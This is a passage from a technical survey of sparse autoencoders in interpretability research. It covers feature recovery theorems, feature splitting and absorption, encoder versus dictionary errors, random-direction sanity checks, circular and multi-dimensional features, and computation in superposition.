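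Tang and colleagues also built a benchmark with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, with each feature active on 1 percent of inputs. A TopK SAE with 16,000 learned features found 85 percent of them, while a ReLU SAE found none. The ReLU SAE had almost 2,800 active features per input when the true number was about ten, so better tuning might have changed the comparison. They looked for the true directions among the encoder rows, which may differ from the feature directions.

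Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, use a different training method, which adjusts the bias of each learned feature so that the feature is active neither too often nor too rarely. They prove that this method recovers all the features when the activation vectors are random sparse combinations of them and some further conditions hold. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a practical version learned more consistent features across runs than TopK did. Training therefore need not stall, but the proof again relies on a random model of which features occur together.

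### Parents and children

Hierarchies violate the assumption that features occur apart. Every text about Labradors is also a text about dogs. Let i be a parent feature and j a child that is active only when i is. Peng and colleagues point out that for any λ ≥ 0,

z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + λz_j) a_i + z_j (a_j − λa_i).

The two λz_j a_i terms cancel when the right side is multiplied out, so the activation vector is unchanged. The new values are still nonnegative. The child is off whenever the parent is off, so each feature is active on exactly the same inputs as before. Only the parent's values and the child's direction have changed, and the activation vectors give no reason to prefer the original pair.

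If the two directions start out perpendicular and λ = 1, the new child direction, scaled to unit length, has a cosine of 0.71 with the old one and −0.71 with the parent. For these two features alone, κ² falls from 1 to at most 0.29. The bound comes from an error that lowers both features equally. Requiring nonnegative codes doesn't exclude this error, because the two features are active together. So the same activation vectors, with the same features active on the same inputs, are compatible with very different restricted eigenvalue constants.

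The ambiguity affects only the child's direction. If a parent has several children, the supports that contain the parent may share no other feature, in which case intersecting their spaces isolates its direction. Every support that contains a child also contains its parent, so intersecting those spaces can give only the plane spanned by both directions. The part of the child's direction perpendicular to the parent's is the same for every λ, up to scale. It would therefore make sense to remove the parent's direction before comparing child features across SAEs.

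Peng and colleagues' Theorem 3 covers families of one parent and two children in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If a family occurs often enough, the theorem guarantees that a learned dictionary has features active on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child. It doesn't guarantee their directions, because the identity makes that impossible.

### Feature splitting and absorption

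Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often fail to recover a broad parent feature intact. In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger SAE replace a broad feature found in a smaller one. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but doesn't activate on some inputs where a narrower one does. For example, a feature for words starting with S doesn't activate on "short" because a narrower feature activates instead.

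A negative λ in the identity shows why. Suppose the parent and child both have value 1 whenever the child is active. Setting λ = −1 changes the parent's value on those inputs to 0 and the child's direction to a_i + a_j, which gives the same fit with one active feature instead of two. If the original directions are perpendicular and we scale the new one to unit length, the sum of the feature values falls from 2 to 1.41. Absorption therefore improves the score under a penalty on either the number of active features or the sum of their values.

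This fits Dorrell's earlier result that a dictionary can't be optimal for squared error plus such a sum if one of its features is active only when another is. The result follows from a condition on pairs of features. Let z̄_j be the average of z_j over all inputs, and suppose the lowest value of z_j is zero. In an optimal dictionary, −a_i · a_j must lie between the lowest and highest values of z_j/z̄_j − 1 on inputs where feature i is off. If feature j is active only when i is, z_j is zero on all those inputs, so the only value is −1. Then a_i · a_j would have to be 1, which would make the two directions identical.

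The condition depends on extreme values, so a single exception can satisfy it. If the directions are perpendicular, the child only has to reach its average value once while the parent is off, and the average of a rare feature is close to zero. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient for a pair of features to be optimal. In an SAE for GPT-2 small, Dorrell found no violations among 14 million pairs on the kind of text used in training, but found some on French and German Wikipedia and on code.

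If an optimal dictionary has a feature for dogs but none for Labradors, it can't leave the whole Labrador direction in the reconstruction error. The dog feature has to include some of that direction, even if the two are perpendicular in the network. An SAE that is too small may therefore learn a direction for a general concept that tilts towards the concept's common subtypes.

Tang and colleagues also show that hierarchies create absorbed patterns of a kind where SAE training can stall.

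Against this, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-and-child pairs in their largest Gemini SAE, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Their experiment on words beginning with "a" shows a parent disappearing and coming back:

| SAE size | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

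Each figure is the share of a group on which the SAE's feature for "a" is active. In the middle row, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" are active instead on most of the words, and their directions contain part of the direction for "a". The largest SAE has both the broad feature and the narrow ones. Across hierarchies of word prefixes, cities and species, single features matched the labels best in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 directions, at every level.

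These findings are compatible with Dorrell's because the objectives differ. His objective penalizes every active value, while a TopK SAE can activate a second feature without penalty as long as no more than k are active in total. When Peng and colleagues raised k in the smaller SAEs to match the largest ones, the dip in the parent feature disappeared. Splitting therefore looks more like a result of too strict a sparsity limit than evidence that the network lacks the broad feature.

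### Correlated supports

Most related features probably fall between random supports and strict hierarchies. "Christmas" often occurs with "December", but not always. In Theorem 2, the constant C grows at least in proportion to 1/ρ. If one feature occurs without another on only a thousandth of its inputs, it must be at least a thousand times as frequent for the same guarantee as a feature that occurs freely. Peng and colleagues assume a common ρ for all pairs, but their proof for feature i uses only the pairs that include i, so strong correlations among other features don't weaken the guarantee for i.

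The existing theorems don't cover real layers. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem allows very restricted sets of supports but needs an impossible number of inputs. Chen and colleagues have a practical algorithm but prove recovery only for random combinations. A theorem for real layers would have to allow strongly correlated supports with a realistic number of inputs, and preferably come with an algorithm that finds the dictionary. MAIS-03, in Levine's list of open problems for mathematicians, also concerns correlated supports.

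Until there is such a theorem, we can still look for the features most at risk. For each learned feature j, we find the feature most often active with it and count the inputs on which j is active without that feature. If there are almost none, we should treat j's direction as known only up to adding a multiple of the other feature's direction. This check can miss absorbed parents, because the learned codes show them as inactive, so it is worth repeating with a larger k.

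## Whether sparse autoencoders achieve the promised recovery

The guarantees for the Lasso and basis pursuit apply to codes that an optimiser computes separately for each input, whereas an SAE computes its code in a single pass through a trained encoder. That code can be wrong because the learned directions are wrong, or because the encoder assigns the wrong coefficients to good directions.

### One step or many

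Iterative soft thresholding solves the Lasso problem by repeating a simple update. For nonnegative codes, the update is

z_new = ReLU(z + ηAᵀ(h − Az) − ηλ),

where η is the step size. The vector h − Az is the part of h that the current code doesn't explain, and the update raises features whose directions point along it. Starting from z = 0, the first step gives

ẑ = ReLU(ηAᵀh − ηλ).

An SAE encoder computes

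ẑ = ReLU(W_enc h + c),

where training chooses the matrix W_enc and the offsets c. The two formulas have the same form, but the optimiser goes on to correct its first answer. Suppose two directions have inner product 0.5 and only the first feature is active, at value 1. With λ = 0.1 and η = 2/3, the first step gives 0.60 for the active feature and 0.27 for the inactive one. The second step gives 0.71 and 0.16, because the inactive feature now competes to explain what is left of h. By the fifth step the inactive feature is at zero, and the active one approaches 0.9.

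An SAE could avoid this error by tilting an encoder row or raising a threshold, but it has to use the same rows and thresholds for every input. The optimiser also needs many steps. Its step size can't exceed one over the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, so it is at most 1/32 in the running example (d = 4,096, m = 131,072, k = 128). Barin Pacela and colleagues give 100 to 300 as the usual number of steps for FISTA, a version that adds momentum to speed up convergence.

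### The amortisation gap

Researchers call the SAE's shortcut amortised inference, and the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal sparse code for every activation.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that a standard encoder can't reach zero error. Let M = W_enc A, so that M_ij is the encoder's reading for feature i when only feature j is active, at value 1. If the encoder is exact, its reading for feature i must be 1 when only feature i is active at value 1. The reading must stay at 1 when feature j is also active, so M_ij = 0. This holds for every pair, so M is the m-by-m identity matrix, which has rank m. But M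 has rank at most d, which is less than m, so the encoder can't be exact.

The theorem is about recovering exact values for every possible code, so it doesn't determine how large the errors are on typical inputs. It also doesn't establish whether the encoder finds the right features. The earlier limits on detecting features with one inner product are more relevant to that question. If the encoder does find the right features, and their directions are linearly independent, ordinary least squares recovers their exact values when there is no noise.

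O'Neill and colleagues' experiments suggest that the encoder matters in practice too. They generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions with 3 active, and scored codes by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each learned feature with a different true one and averages the absolute correlations between their values. With the true dictionary supplied, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10 percent higher than the SAE encoder, and optimising each input's code scored highest. However, they describe the active values as normally distributed, so half would be negative. A single ReLU output can't represent a feature that takes both signs, which may explain part of the optimiser's advantage.

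### Separating the dictionary from the encoder

Barin Pacela and colleagues tested the two parts separately. They drew a random dictionary and generated codes with k active features, each with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The task was to tell whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data.

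The earlier example of red, green and blue directions at 120 degrees shows why this shift is hard for a linear probe. If red always occurs with green in training, the inputs with red at 0.5 lie on a line parallel to the green direction, and a probe that uses this line as its boundary detects red above 0.5 without error. When red occurs with blue instead, the correct boundary is parallel to the blue direction. If the red and blue values are both uniform, the old probe misses three quarters of the inputs with red above 0.5. Basis pursuit restricted to nonnegative values still recovers red exactly.

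The comparison used up to 10,000 features, with k = 10 and 5,000 training inputs. One method, DL-FISTA, learns a dictionary by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates.

| Directions | How the code is computed | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA on each input | At least 0.95, or 0.83 on new combinations |
| Learned by DL-FISTA | FISTA on each input | About 0.75–0.95 on smaller problems, 0.3 with 10,000 features |
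| Learned by an SAE | FISTA on each input | About 0.15–0.4, with an exception for TopK |
| Learned by an SAE | SAE encoder | About 0.15–0.4 |
| None | Linear map fitted to the true codes | Below 0.1 with 10,000 features |

Given the true dictionary, FISTA solved the problem at every size tested. Replacing the SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping its learned directions made little difference. Tuning λ raised the score from 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs with 5,000 features, but the true dictionary still gave about 0.95. Barin Pacela and colleagues conclude that the learned directions limit recovery more than the encoder does. Better directions also helped with the task. With up to 500 features, DL-FISTA codes gave 92 percent accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83 percent for a probe on the activations.

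The exception is the TopK SAE with 100 features, where the encoder looks like the weaker part. Its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on them scored 0.87 on new combinations. But about half the features that its own encoder activated were wrong. For TopK with more features, the paper contradicts itself: the text says this advantage vanishes, while a caption says that cosines stay above 0.9 at every size. The conclusion about directions is therefore better supported for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. (JumpReLU sets readings below a learned threshold to zero.)

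The failures with thousands of features may come partly from a lack of data. With 5,000 features and 5,000 inputs, each feature is active on only about ten inputs. In the experiment with 100 features, DL-FISTA scored about 0.5 at the same ratio of inputs to features (100 inputs) and about 0.98 with 1,000 inputs. The SAEs still scored poorly with up to 100,000 inputs. ReLU and TopK codes levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, and JumpReLU fell below 0.1.

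A more expressive encoder also failed on a new combination of features. In a problem with three features in two dimensions, adding a hidden layer of 256 units made recovery almost perfect on combinations used in training. But the encoder assigned every input with the new combination to a pair of features that had appeared together in training.

Nobody can repeat this comparison on a language model, because the model's true dictionary is unknown. Barin Pacela and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the codes for eight text datasets. On Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8 percent for DL-FISTA, 95.6 percent for the raw activations and 94.6 percent for a TopK SAE. The experiment shows that optimising each code is practical with 16,384 directions, but the differences in accuracy are small and the test data contained no combinations deliberately withheld from training.

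### Encoders with more steps

An encoder can run a fixed number of steps, as a middle ground between a single step and a full optimisation. The classic design, LISTA, turns each step of iterative soft thresholding into a layer with its own learned weights, and usually needs 10 to 20 layers. Vompa's IHT-SAE starts from a TopK code. It then repeatedly computes what that code leaves unexplained, adjusts all the feature values together using learned step sizes, and keeps the k largest.

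A matching-pursuit SAE, by contrast, never revises a feature's value after setting it. Suppose two features have values 1 and 0.8, and their directions have inner product 0.5. Matching pursuit first assigns 1.4 to the stronger feature, which includes 0.4 of interference from the weaker one. It then assigns only 0.6 to the weaker feature. Methods that keep adjusting both values can correct these errors.

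The benefit of extra steps depends on the model. The table adds IHT-SAE to the earlier results for Vompa's TopK and matching-pursuit SAEs, with the loss again measured after the SAE's output replaces the activations:

| Encoder | Variance explained, CLIP | Rise in loss, CLIP | Rise in loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 steps | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
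| IHT-SAE, 16 steps | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Most of the gain on CLIP comes within four steps, but running 16 steps makes results on Qwen worse. Vompa attributes matching pursuit's advantage on Qwen to a few extreme values, which matching pursuit can subtract before fitting smaller features. Each SAE learned its own dictionary, so we can't attribute the differences to the encoders alone.

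An SAE that reconstructs activations better may not have learned better features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic activations with known features. They found that matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data better but fitted the interference between features instead of learning the true ones. A stronger encoder can compensate for wrong feature directions, so low reconstruction error is weaker evidence that the directions are right.

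### Good scores from random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well an SAE can reconstruct data without learning the right directions. They first generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active features, and gave each SAE the correct size and sparsity. A TopK SAE limits the number of active features on each input, while a BatchTopK SAE limits only the average number. When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK explained about 67 percent of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 true directions with a cosine above 0.8. TopK matched 99.9 percent of the directions. With a realistic spread of frequencies, all four SAE types tested explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK found 43 percent of the directions and the others only 7 to 9 percent, mainly those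 of the most frequent features.

Code recovery is hard in this problem. The earlier formula for recovering one fixed code with a random dictionary, 2k ln(m/k) + 5k/4, gives 228 dimensions, more than twice the number available. Nonnegative values reduce the requirement somewhat, but we might not recover the right codes even with the true dictionary. TopK's success in the first case shows that an SAE can sometimes learn directions under such conditions, so we have to score directions and codes separately.

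Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B while keeping some of the weights at or near their random initial values. A frozen decoder keeps its initial directions, and a frozen encoder keeps its initial rows. In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial direction. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features out of 73,728.

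| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy using one feature | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The accuracy column shows how well the best single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing tests whether changing selected features can make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that its language is French. In automatic interpretation, a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict which texts activate it. These predictions were right 88 percent of the time for the soft-frozen SAE, compared with 90 percent for the fully trained SAE.

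The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it sounds, because a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a true direction perpendicular to that starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, an unrelated random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with the true direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted region around any starting point, which rules out exact matches but still allows partial ones.

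The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control. Its variance explained and editing score are much lower than the trained SAE's, but its accuracy with one feature is almost the same. Across the models and layers tested, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better on accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons and on editing in 20 of 30. Training clearly improves something, but we can't tell from these gaps whether the improvement comes from finding the network's features.

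### Why these scores don't establish recovery

A large dictionary can explain much of any vector. If we choose the 160 directions that best align with a pure noise vector in 2,304 dimensions, out of 73,728 random ones, and fit their values by least squares, I roughly calculate that they explain about 43 percent of its squared length. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder also explained 43 percent when its directions were uniformly random. (The 57 percent in the table comes from random directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations.) The same calculation gives about 27 percent for the running example, so we should compare an SAE's reconstruction there with 27 percent rather than zero.

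Even perfect reconstruction wouldn't identify the code. For the previous section's two features that always occur together, many dictionaries fit the data exactly with equally sparse codes. Reconstruction can still be useful for comparing similar SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues ran eight SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, and the ranking by variance explained almost matched the ranking by direction recovery. But the best SAE explained 95 percent of the variance with an average best-match cosine of only 0.83, below the 0.98 that the Lasso bound would need in the running example. Such rankings can also fail when the encoder changes, as matching pursuit shows.

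Interpretability scores measure whether someone can describe when a learned feature is active. A mixture of two features can score well if they occur in similar texts, even though its direction and values match neither. Accuracy with a single feature can also be inflated, because the evaluation picks the best of tens of thousands of features and some will track a concept by chance. O'Neill and colleagues found that features from an encoder with a hidden layer had a median description score of 0.83 on GPT-2 small, compared with about 0.6 for a standard SAE. This is a good reason not to assume that stronger encoders produce obscure features, but it isn't evidence that the codes are correct.

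### A test with known features

We can test recovery directly on synthetic data before applying an SAE to a real layer.

1. **Make the problem solvable.** With m = 4,096 features and k = 16 active, the formula for one fixed code gives about 197 dimensions, so d = 256 leaves some room. About 256,000 inputs would make each feature active roughly a thousand times. FISTA on the true dictionary should recover the codes. If it doesn't, lower k before blaming the SAE.
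2. **Vary coherence and co-occurrence separately.** Start with random directions and independent features. Then add nearly parallel pairs and clusters of directions without changing which features occur together. Separately, keep the directions random and add topics, parent-and-child features and combinations withheld from training. The standard SynthSAEBench model has correlations and hierarchy, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes its directions as random unit vectors, so it doesn't cover the first kind of variation.
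3. **Score directions.** Match each decoder column to a different true direction and report the distribution of cosines. An average can hide the loss of all the rare features.
4. **Score codes.** For the matched features, report what share of the activated features are truly active, what share of the truly active ones the SAE finds, and the error in their values. Do this for familiar and withheld combinations.
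5. **Swap the parts.** Run the combinations below with several random seeds, tuning λ for each dictionary.

| Dictionary | How the code is computed | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | The best recovery to expect |
| True | Encoder trained with this dictionary fixed | The loss caused by the encoder alone |
| Learned | FISTA | The loss caused by the directions |
| Learned | SAE encoder | The performance of the actual SAE |
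| Random, frozen | Encoder trained with this dictionary fixed | The score available without learning directions |

If the third row scores much better than the fourth, the layer needs a better encoder. If both score badly while the first scores well, the dictionary needs improvement. Coherence may change this diagnosis, since nearly parallel directions make errors more likely in a single-step encoder even when the learned directions are accurate.

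On a real layer, only the last three rows are available, and we can compare them only on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen versions on the same data with the same settings as the full SAE and comparing the scores on each evaluation separately. TopK SAEs recovered features almost perfectly on synthetic data but didn't clearly beat their frozen versions on Gemma, so passing the synthetic test isn't enough to trust an SAE on a language model. Failing the test is more informative because, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue, an SAE that can't recover features from data built as sparse sums of directions is very unlikely to do so on a real model.

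## Whether a feature is one direction and whether the network uses it

The recovery theorems assume h = Az + w, which gives each feature one direction and one value. They don't establish that anything later in the network depends on the recovered values.

### Days of the week in a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-dimensional feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Its examples are latitude and longitude, which could be independent, and dog breeds, which exclude each other. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate limits the other's value and both are usually nonzero.

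To find features that span more than one direction, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE directions with high cosine similarity and plotted the part of the activation vectors that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The search found few other interpretable cases, and they don't know whether the method missed some or the models contain few.

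They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral answered 31 and 125. To intervene, they fitted a map from the five main components of the activations to a circle, moved "Monday" to the position of another day, and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire layer from a prompt about the other day, so the circle's plane carries enough information about the day to determine the answer.

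Seven separate on-off features that happen to lie in a plane might also pass that test. But when Engels and colleagues moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer changed with the angle. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" also landed between Monday and Sunday, so position on the circle seems to represent time continuously.

A dictionary could represent the plane with two perpendicular directions and signed values, but an SAE's sparsity penalty favours many similar directions around the circle. A point halfway between the two perpendicular directions needs both of them, with values that sum to 1.41 times its length, while a direction pointing straight at it needs one value equal to its length. If only one direction may be active at a time, I calculate that 19 evenly spaced directions are needed to leave less than 1 percent of a continuous circle unexplained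 on average. Neighbours would then have a cosine of 0.95, and since all 19 lie in one plane, the restricted eigenvalue constant κ would be zero, as it was for the heptagon of days.

Even when an SAE splits a plane into several directions, intervening in the plane they span can still change the model's answer. Engels and colleagues repeated the weekday intervention in Mistral's layer 8 using the plane spanned by a group of SAE directions. The new answer's logit (the model's raw score for that token) exceeded the old answer's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the activations. When they applied the same two planes to layer 6, the new answer still led by 2.32 with the SAE plane but had no lead with the fitted plane.

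### Sparse blocks

We can adapt the Lasso theorem to such features by making blocks of directions sparse instead of single directions. Let the columns of V_g be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace of feature g, and let z_g be the feature's position in that subspace. Then

h = Σ_g V_g z_g + w,

where at most s blocks are active. The group Lasso charges λ‖z_g‖ for each block, the length of its value, instead of λ times the sum of absolute values. This charge doesn't depend on which axes we choose inside the plane, which suits a circle because it has no natural axes.

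The derivation of the error bound goes through with lengths in place of absolute values. The error δ lies in the cone

Σ_{g off} ‖δ_g‖ ≤ 3 Σ_{g on} ‖δ_g‖,

and the block form of the restricted eigenvalue condition requires ‖Σ_g V_g δ_g‖ ≥ κ‖δ‖ for every such δ. If λ is at least twice the largest value of ‖V_gᵀw‖, the error is at most 3λ√s/κ².

For the days of the week, seven linearly dependent columns become one block with two perpendicular columns. Mistaking Tuesday for Monday is now an error of position within an active block and no longer makes κ zero. With 131,072 planes and Gaussian noise, the largest ‖V_gᵀw‖ is about 4.9 standard deviations, the same as for 131,072 single directions. Larger blocks have more noise, and in a block of 100 dimensions its length is already about 10 standard deviations.

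This fixes only the dependence within a block. Engels and colleagues propose a version of the superposition hypothesis in which different features have nearly orthogonal subspaces, meaning that unit vectors from two different subspaces have an inner product of at most some small μ. In the cone, the lengths of the block errors sum to at most 4√s‖δ‖, so the interaction between blocks can reduce ‖Σ_g V_g δ_g‖² by at most 16sμ‖δ‖², which gives κ² ≥ 1 − 16sμ. But the Welch bound, applied to one unit vector from each plane, shows that 65,536 planes in 4,096 dimensions must have μ of at least 0.0151, so this lower bound on κ² can be positive only when at most four blocks are active. Near-orthogonality is therefore as weak a guarantee for blocks as coherence was for single directions, and getting a useful value of κ would again require checking the blocks that occur together.

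We would also need to know the blocks. Grouping by cosine similarity found the weekday plane, but the first principal component of such a group usually tracks how strongly the feature is active, so the block may need three dimensions. Too low a similarity threshold will merge unrelated features, and too high a threshold will split the weekday circle into pieces.

### Does everything have a direction?

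*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) questions the more ambitious premise that all features are directions, and the hope that a complete list of those directions would explain the network. Researchers often say that networks represent features as directions, which could mean some features or all of them. Successful probes and SAEs support the claim about some features. Smith later wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong".

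An example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows how the strong claim can fail. A chess program may tend to bring its queen out early even though no variable in it represents that policy. The tendency comes from how the program's parts interact. If a language model has tendencies of this kind, no dictionary will contain them, however well it reconstructs the activations.

I think the best reply is that features add even if some aren't one-dimensional. In the July 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, published shortly before Smith's post, Olah argues that mathematical linearity is the deeper property and that most interpretability methods could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change. By linearity he means that a layer represents two features together by adding their vectors, and a stronger feature by a longer vector. The block version above relies on this property.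 The reply deals with circles but not with the chess program's habit. However, a recovery theorem doesn't need the strong hypothesis. It can cover the linear features alone if the rest of h, treated as the remainder w, is small enough.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also challenges addition and scaling. Hewitt trained a single steering vector (a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) that steered the model towards a different task at each of four lengths. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

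These results are evidence against assuming that any direction that steers well represents a concept, with the vector's length as the concept's strength. They are weaker evidence against h = Az + w, because that model describes the activations that real inputs produce. Hewitt's vectors come from optimisation, and the layer may never produce them at all four lengths. Hewitt expects this objection, but sees no reason to call SAE directions or differences of means more natural, and asks anyone who disagrees to define "natural" precisely. One possible definition includes only directions and lengths that occur in the layer on ordinary text. Whether the four-task vector meets this definition would have to be tested. Hewitt also grants that some directions may behave linearly.

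### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

The other half of the superposition hypothesis, that features outnumber dimensions, was challenged in late 2026. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. On this account, much of what looks like arbitrary mixing is a neuron's original function extending to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

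Cammarata says the 90 percent depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one job. Tigges and colleagues avoid part of this problem by deleting weak activations. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. They still found some neurons with several unrelated roles. inneratom-ai points out that the experiment left a shared group of neurons untouched, and that counting it raises the share of active neurons kept from about 8 to 18 percent.

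Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what neurons output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", although the inputs look unrelated. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

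This is good evidence against the idea that MLP neurons are arbitrary mixtures, but even neurons that each represented a single feature would have overlapping outputs in the residual stream. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to that stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 MLP layers with 14,336 neurons each, so about 459,000 such vectors share 4,096 dimensions, or 112 per dimension. Shone and Dunlap also find that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which suggests that these vectors share one set of coordinates rather than using a new set at each layer.

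Many neurons may write nearly the same thing, so the count doesn't prove that the stream holds more than 4,096 separate features. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The neurons also don't give us a dictionary for sparse recovery. According to inneratom-ai, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. Its residual stream has only 5,376 dimensions, so there are 53 times as many active values as equations, and no decoder could work out the neurons' individual activations from the final vector alone. If the stream has a sparse code, its features must be combinations of many neurons' outputs.

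Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, similarly expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs more compression, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. This seems the most plausible reading of the current evidence.

### Storing features and computing new ones

A layer also has to do something with the features it receives. Suppose the next layer must find out which pairs of features are active together, such as "red" and "square". A neuron can read the sum of the two feature values, which is 2 when both are active and at most 1 otherwise, and apply a threshold in between. For random directions and random supports, Li and colleagues show that with the best common threshold every pair comes out right once the width exceeds

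k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))².

In the running example (d = 4,096, m = 131,072, k = 128), the required width is about 25,800, roughly three times the 8,130 needed to read single features. The two requirements converge when k is tiny compared with m. However, this is only the width of the vector being read. The construction also uses a separate neuron for each pair of features, which means 8.6 billion neurons in this example.

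*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), by Hänni and colleagues, describes a single layer that computes the pairwise ANDs of its input features with far fewer neurons than outputs. Each feature connects to a random subset of neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 0 if only one of its features is active and 1 if two are. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both "red" and "square" estimates whether both are present, with errors when other active features connect to the same neurons.

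This works for every pair at once because the wiring follows one simple rule. Computing an arbitrary selection of pairs is harder, and Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) established the first lower bounds for it. Such bounds come from a counting argument. Specifying one pair out of 8.6 billion takes 33 bits, and the network's weights must hold that information for every pair it computes. A square weight matrix at width 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, which at 8 bits each can specify about four million pairs. The number of specified outputs can therefore grow only about as fast as the square of the width, whereas for a fixed k the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially. So a dictionary may satisfy a recovery theorem with far more features than the next layer could combine in arbitrary ways. As Shi and colleagues note, this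 gap between storing and computing features applies to networks that must handle every task in a family. A single task with a regular pattern may need far fewer weights.

It was unclear for some time whether training ever finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues built a toy model in which 50 ReLU neurons had to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs, and the trained network did better than the obvious strategy of handling 50 inputs and ignoring the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then traced the advantage to a residual connection that mixed the inputs into the targets, rather than to neurons each helping to compute several outputs. Without that connection, the trained network used the obvious strategy.

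A 2026 version of the model shows that gradient descent can find computation in superposition. It drops the residual connection and trains on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones. The network then learns all 100 inputs about equally well. Each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, much like the random wiring above, and the output weights are close to a pseudoinverse of the input weights. Every exponent tested above 2 gave the same kind of solution. Whether gradient descent finds computation in superposition therefore depends on the loss, and language models train on neither squared nor fourth-power error.

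### What interventions add

A recoverable feature may be irrelevant to a task. GPT-2 represents days and months as clear circles, yet it correctly answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions, about what guessing would give. A decoder could identify the day with high accuracy, but that accuracy wouldn't explain any of the model's answers.

No condition on A can detect whether the network uses a feature. Let f(h) be the model's score for some answer. A small change of size t along feature direction a_i changes the score by about t times ∇f · a_i, and the gradient ∇f depends on the weights after the layer. Two networks could therefore have the same activations and dictionary while one of them does not use feature i at all. Cammarata makes this kind of argument about a well-known circuit in InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons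 so that later neurons could recover it, but no later neuron uses that combination, although it exists.

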